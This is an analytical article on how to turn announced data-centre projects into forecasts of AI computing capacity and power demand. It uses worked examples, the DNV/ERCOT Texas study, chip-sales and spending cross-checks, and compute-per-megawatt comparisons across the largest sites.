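People remember Detroit's Ragweed Acres and St. Louis's Hiroshima Flats because the land stood empty. Sites that were rebuilt on schedule seldom got nicknames. Suppose cities cleared 1,000 sites and 50 were still empty twenty years later, and that historians and journalists covered 40 of the empty sites but only 19 of the 950 rebuilt ones. A reader of all 59 accounts would find that 68% of the sites had failed, although the true share was 5%.

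HUD's acreage figures avoid this problem because they cover the whole programme, including sites that nobody wrote about. They still cannot be used to estimate a completion rate for data centres, because data centres differ so much from cleared land in demand, financing and freedom to move.

Stories of rescued sites are just as selective. Mount Pleasant, Abilene and Cheyenne attracted attention partly because Microsoft or Google took them over, while Data City, the Texas campus that showed no sign of progress, attracted much less. The three rescues show that a failed project can leave a site that someone else wants, but not how often this happens. All three sites had advantages that a typical speculative site lacks, such as infrastructure, approvals or a working campus next door.

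Data sets can also over-represent projects that get built. Epoch AI's hub, launched in November 2025, initially covered 13 of the largest US data centres, with about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity largely from its cooling equipment, which is absent before construction. The sites it covers are therefore more likely to be completed than those in the pipeline as a whole.

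Even the basic counts needed for an unbiased rate are hard to find. Yglesias (2026) writes in *There’s an awful lot we don’t know about data centers* that he abandoned an article because he could not find out how many data centres companies had built in 2025 compared with earlier years.

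## How to turn announcements into a forecast of computing capacity

Forecasters who lack a reliable completion rate can still estimate future computing capacity by adding up projects, extending past growth, or working from chip sales and company spending. Speculative announcements affect these three methods very differently.

Adding up announced projects is the forecasting method most easily inflated, because every press release can enlarge the total. One recent estimate of this kind is that developers may build about 35% of announced US capacity (EconoTimes, *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity*, 2026). The article does not name the estimate's author. It also does not say when the capacity would open, so the figure is of little use for predicting a particular year. The article also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that about half of the capacity planned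 for the next few years might be ready on schedule.

A forecast that extends past growth leaves out speculative projects as long as the past figures include only running sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and an unbuilt site cannot set that record.

Chip sales are similarly reliable because they have already happened. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW to run at full power. Spending plans are less certain because they are also announcements, but they come from companies that have the money. Fortune (2026) reports that in April 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its planned capital spending for the year to $180–190 billion and said it expected a significant increase in 2027.

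### Adding up projects

A forecast from a list of projects needs three numbers for each one:

expected capacity at a date = sum over distinct projects of (size × chance of completion × chance of being ready by the date if completed)

A campus that its developer has announced at three sites counts once. A campus that will open in phases should go into the list as several projects, so that a 50 MW first phase does not bring 1.2 GW with it. A forecast of electricity demand needs one more factor:

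expected load = expected capacity × share of that capacity in use

Suppose a tracker lists 60 GW. Of this, 10 GW is under construction and 10 GW has permits and contracts but no construction yet. Developers have only announced the other 40 GW, and half of that consists of duplicates. For illustration, let the chances of running by the forecast date be 80%, 30% and 2%:

(10 × 80%) + (10 × 30%) + (20 × 2%) = 11.4 GW

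The forecast is 19% of the headline figure. Projects that developers have only announced make up two thirds of the list but contribute just 0.4 GW to the forecast. The table shows how the forecast changes when one input is changed at a time.

| Input, with its original value | Lower forecast | Higher forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for projects under construction (80%) | 9.4 GW at 60% | 12.9 GW at 95% |
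| Chance for permitted and contracted projects (30%) | 9.4 GW at 10% | 13.4 GW at 50% |
| Chance for announced projects (2%) | 11.0 GW at 0% | 13.0 GW at 10% |
| Duplicates among announced projects (half) | 11.2 GW if three quarters | 11.8 GW if none |

When the forecast date is this close, a forecaster learns most by investigating the 20 GW that is under construction or ready to start. Finding every duplicate announcement would hardly change the forecast.

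Some of Epoch AI's June 2026 projections provide a small test of how likely projects under construction are to meet their targets. Epoch AI expected four sites to reach at least 800,000 H100 equivalents each by early November. Colossus 2 and Abilene reached their targets on schedule, and New Carlisle reached its target on 19 October, four months late. Meta's Prometheus campus was due to reach a million H100 equivalents by 1 October, but Epoch AI's latest figure is 770,000, though part of that gap could come from a revised estimate. All four sites were already partly running and had rich companies behind them, so a typical project under construction probably does no better.

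Duplicates matter more for distant dates. Each chance in the example combines completion with timing. The 80% could be a 95% chance of completion and an 84% chance of being ready in time, the 30% could be 75% and 40%, and the 2% could be 20% and 10%. By a much later date, every project that developers will ever complete is ready, and only the chances of completion remain:

(10 × 95%) + (10 × 75%) + (20 × 20%) = 21 GW

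Announced projects now supply 4 GW, and failing to remove duplicates would add another 4 GW. The result is 35% of the headline figure, which matches the EconoTimes estimate only by coincidence. The same list can therefore have a realisation rate of 19% by one date and 35% by another.

These percentages also don't transfer to other lists. If developers announced another 160 GW, again half duplicates and the rest with a 2% chance of being built in the near term, the announced total would rise to 220 GW but the near-term forecast would rise only to 13 GW, or 6% of the total. Applying the old 19% to the new total would give 42 GW.

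A list can also leave out real capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its site-by-site data covered only 44% of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026. Forecasts several years ahead also need an allowance for projects not yet announced.

### A site-by-site forecast for Texas

The consulting firm DNV and ERCOT finished a forecast of this kind in February 2026. Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues started with 407 Texas sites in the Baxtel directory and 244 requests for grid connections (*Predicting the Unpredictable*). They checked 41 of the sites and 40 of the requests, using press reports, permits, satellite images, regulatory records and interviews with developers. Their sample favoured large projects and covered 55% of the megawatts.

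For each project, they judged how likely it was to be completed, when it would start computing, how large it would be and in what phases it would open. They then extended the results to the rest of the Baxtel list. They concluded that the 40 grid requests they had checked included most of the viable ones, so few of the other 204 could be viable.

Developers said that planning and permits take four to six years in Texas and construction another 1.5 to 2.5. Any site that opens by 2027 should therefore have been on one of the lists in 2025. The table gives the forecast of installed capacity in gigawatts, including cryptocurrency sites.

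| Case | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.2 | 13.7 | 19.4 | 39.8 | 44.5 | 44.8 |
| Base | 10.2 | 14.7 | 35.8 | 43.9 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| High | 10.2 | 30.7 | 39.9 | 44.2 | 44.8 | 45.8 |

The study's summary gives a 2027 range of 19.4 to 39.4 GW, slightly narrower than the range in the detailed forecast. Nearly all of this twofold range comes from timing. In the high case, projects open a year earlier than in the base case where possible. In the low case, they open one or two years later, and the forecast allows for some never being completed.

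The cases converge near 45 GW by 2030 because they all use the same projects from 2025 and add no new ones. Rosenberg and colleagues expect developers to have opened or abandoned much of what they were planning by then. 45 GW is still not a safe prediction, because the low case's allowance for failed projects has almost no effect by 2030, leaving it only 25 MW below the base case. If a fifth of the 34.6 GW that the base case adds after 2025 were never built, the 2030 total would be about 38 GW.

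The base case also requires growth to speed up suddenly. It adds 21 GW in 2027, whereas installed capacity in ERCOT's area rose from 5.8 to 9.0 GW between August 2024 and July 2025. The whole country added 13.1 GW in that time. The high case requires Texas to triple its capacity during 2026, which almost certainly won't happen now that ERCOT's audit has delayed new connections. The low case looks like the better guide for 2027.

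For later years the study uses outside forecasts of national growth and a statistical model of each county's share of that growth. Its base case is 42 GW in 2030 and 48 GW in 2035. The 2030 figure includes new projects but is lower than the 44.8 GW from existing projects alone, so the two parts of the study are not quite consistent.

Speculative announcements can indirectly affect the county model, because it predicts each county's share of growth from that county's existing pipeline. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they could not remove duplicates as carefully outside Texas as within it. They also had data on only one year of changes, and that year was extraordinary. Some of the national forecasts they used came with only general explanations of their methods. ERCOT's earlier forecast, which discounted grid requests by past realisation rates, grows much faster after 2027. Rosenberg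 and colleagues attribute this partly to its starting list, which included many large projects that nobody could identify well enough to check.

### Whether old load patterns fit AI sites

To convert capacity into electricity demand, Rosenberg and colleagues examined meter readings from 54 Texas data centres. At sites that had operated for at least four and a half years, the highest load on record levelled off, on average, at 40–50% of approved power after two years. The peak on a typical day was about 20% of approved power for the first 1,000 days, then rose gradually to 30%.

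The readings end in August 2025, so these older sites had started computing by early 2021, before the AI boom. Only six of the 54 were large AI sites. Owners of large AI sites have a stronger reason to keep them busy, because AI chips are expensive and soon go out of date. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres use 60–80% of capacity on average, which also suggests heavier use.

However, the Texas figures are shares of approved power, while Epoch AI's are shares of built capacity. If a developer has approval for 500 MW, installs equipment for 300 MW, and has a peak load of 225 MW, the peak is 45% of approved power but 75% of built capacity. The difference between old and new sites may therefore be smaller than the difference between the percentages.

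This distinction also raises a problem with the study's own load forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues measured load as a share of approved power, then applied that share to installed capacity. In the example, their method would predict a load of 135 MW (45% of 300 MW), well below the actual 225 MW. If developers often install less than their approved power, the study's forecast is too low. In its base case, 48 GW of installed capacity draws only 14.1 GW when the grid is busiest in 2035.

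Large AI sites also varied a lot in how long they took to start computing once they had power. At least half of the six started immediately, but the slowest quarter took about two years or more. Six sites are too few for a reliable average, but they suggest that forecasters should ask for evidence of computing, since a site can have power long before it starts computing.

### Why projects fail together

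The 11.4 GW in the earlier example is an average, and its margin of error depends on whether projects fail for separate reasons. If the 40 GW of distinct capacity consists of 80 projects of 500 MW each, and their outcomes are independent, the total built will be between roughly 9 and 14 GW nine times out of ten, because unexpected failures and successes mostly cancel out.

Now suppose that conditions for the whole industry are equally likely to be good or bad:

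| Chance of running by the date | Good conditions | Bad conditions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Permitted and contracted | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Only announced | 3.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Expected capacity | 15.2 GW | 7.6 GW | 11.4 GW |

The average has not changed, but the range is now about 6 to 17 GW. More projects would not narrow it much. With 800 projects of 50 MW instead of the 80 larger ones, the total would range from about 11 to 12 GW if their outcomes were independent. If they shared the same conditions, it would still be close to either 8 or 15 GW.

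A single problem can hold up many data-centre projects at once. Projects order transformers and turbines from the same few manufacturers, so one factory's backlog can delay dozens of them. A rule change can also affect many sites, as when the Texas audit stopped 17 finished applications from going ahead. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) reports that projects due in 2028 or later are more exposed to new regulation, because most of those due in 2027 are already progressing. It identifies Texas and Georgia as high-risk states and cites a separate estimate that 10–15 GW of 2027 capacity is at risk of delay.

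Projects that look unrelated can depend on the same customers and financial backers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five data centres with a combined 1,428 MW for computers. They have different developers or partnerships, but all five will lease their space to the cloud company Fluidstack, which will supply it to the AI company Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. A forecast that treated the five projects as independent would miss their shared dependence on Fluidstack and Google. Google's support reduces the risk, since Google could take over the lease at one of the sites.

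One project's failure can sometimes help another. Microsoft took the space that OpenAI gave up at Abilene, and a cancelled project can release scarce equipment. Local opposition does not appear to have caused a general downturn so far. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reports delays, cancellations and local bans but finds that construction starts are still rising strongly. A forecast should still have a wider range than it would if projects failed independently, but it need not assume that every site will fail in a bad year.

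### How far past growth can be extended

The record for power at a single AI site rose from 237 MW at Google's Papillion campus in August 2024 to 946 MW at Colossus 2 in June 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the record grows 2.3-fold each year (90% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.7). Extending this trend to late November 2026 gives a record of about 1,400 MW. Epoch AI's latest figure, 1,246 MW at Colossus 2, is about 150 MW lower, but its estimates are often off by more than that.

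The trend is based on only six records, two of which New Carlisle set by beating its own earlier record. The three record-breaking sites due in 2028 have about half the power that the trend predicts, and a line fitted through the planned sites rises by a factor of only 1.5 a year. Epoch AI regards this as weak evidence of a slowdown. One reason for caution is that Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started, which keeps out speculative projects but could also leave out a campus built quickly enough to open in 2028.

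Longer lead times are a more general reason to expect growth to slow. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that each tenfold increase in computing capacity adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about six months, but a large data centre takes one to three years and a new chip factory four to five. Investors would also want to see returns before paying for the next increase. On these assumptions, OpenAI would own a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment around 2035, rather than around 2030 as past growth would suggest. The delay could be shorter if companies find faster ways to build, as xAI did when it finished the first Colossus in 122 days.

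The size of the largest site is also a poor guide to the national total, which depends on how many sites there are. In the outside forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues used, data-centre electricity use grows by only 5–15% a year between 2025 and 2035, and even at 15% it would take five years to double. These forecasts cover all data centres, including many older ones that are hardly growing.

AI capacity alone is expected to grow much faster. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, and Epoch AI forecast that American AI capacity could rise from around 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems. That increase looks less extreme now that the 99 sites Epoch AI covers, most of them in the United States, already have a combined site power of 20.4 GW.

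### Checking the total against chips and money

Chips that manufacturers have sold need electricity somewhere, even if nobody knows which building they are in. Epoch AI calculates:

power needed = number of chips × rated power of each chip × 2.5

The multiplier of 2.5 allows for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment, so a million chips rated at 1 kW each would need 2.5 GW. It comes from one type of Nvidia server. The rated power is a maximum, so the estimate of 30 GW for the end of 2025 is higher than actual consumption. The estimate also leaves out small manufacturers and includes some extrapolated sales.

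Chip shipments can reveal growth that a list of projects misses. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of computing power in TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled from the second quarter to the third. Those chips will soon need powered buildings, whether or not a tracker has found those buildings. Shipments are much less useful for forecasting 2030, because customers have not yet bought the chips for that year.

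Spending gives a rough check on the same total. Tom's Hardware puts the spending plans of the largest technology companies at $725 billion. S&P Global (2026) cites a capital cost of $25–30 billion per gigawatt, while The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said it can be as much as $50 billion. Dividing the plans by these costs gives 14.5 to 29 GW. The companies also spend on land, replacements and sites that will open years later, so even 14.5 GW may be too high for a single year.

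It can be more useful to reverse the calculation and work out what the forecast capacity would cost. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the 60 GW in the earlier example would cost $1.8 trillion, or about two and a half years of spending at $725 billion a year. The forecast 11.4 GW would cost about $340 billion. The Information does a similar calculation for McKinsey's projection that data-centre demand could reach 156 GW by 2030, which might require nearly $7 trillion. That is almost ten years of spending at the same rate, although some of the 156 GW already exists and spending is rising fast.

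Whether spending can keep rising depends increasingly on outside investors. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while cash from their operations was growing by 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, but Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. Companies have started to raise money elsewhere. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds.

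Anthropic's expansion suggests that lenders are willing to lend a lot. It announced a $50 billion investment in November 2025, when its annual revenue was running below $9 billion. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, with about $15.2 billion for the five data centres and $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's chips. The chipmaker Broadcom backs $30 billion of the chip debt. Most of that pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing pays 8.5%. Lenders without the backing are also repaid last, which explains part of the difference.

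Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth at the leading AI companies. But The Information calls capital the main bottleneck in its introduction to a discussion with executives from three smaller cloud companies. Both could be right, because few developers have Google or Broadcom to reassure their lenders.

### Why gigawatts are not computing power

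Even a perfect forecast of gigawatts would leave a lot of uncertainty about computing capacity. The table uses Epoch AI's latest figures for the five largest sites.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100 equivalents | H100 equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 | 1,139 |
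| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |

If the 11.4 GW in the earlier example were all IT power, it could run about 9 million H100 equivalents at New Carlisle's ratio or 14 million at Abilene's. If it were site power, with a typical overhead of 30%, the computers would get 8.8 GW, enough for about 7–11 million.

Newer chips also do more with each watt. Google's Papillion campus, which held the power record in August 2024, had only about 340 H100 equivalents per megawatt. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing at one site has grown 3.3-fold a year, compared with 2.3-fold for power, which suggests that computing per watt is rising by about 40% a year at the largest sites. This estimate is rough because the two records often belong to different sites and the annual growth in computing could plausibly be from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold.

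If computing power per watt grows 40% a year, a 500 MW campus that opened two years late with the newest chips would have about twice the computing power it would have had on time. Its users would still lose two years of computing, but a forecast that kept the original chip count would underestimate what the campus could eventually do. Owners can also replace old chips at existing sites, which raises computing power without adding electrical capacity.

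How much computing capacity a gigawatt provides also depends on the chips available in a country. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI, which put Horinger's IT power at about 150 MW in February 2026. That is 16% of the 946 MW that Colossus 2 had in June. Applying an American ratio of computing capacity to power would therefore overestimate the capacity of Chinese data centres.

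H100 equivalents are an imperfect measure because they compare only the peak number of calculations per second. How fast a chatbot answers also depends on how fast the chips can read from memory and communicate with one another, so two campuses with the same number of H100 equivalents could serve very different numbers of users. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that takes both speeds into account.
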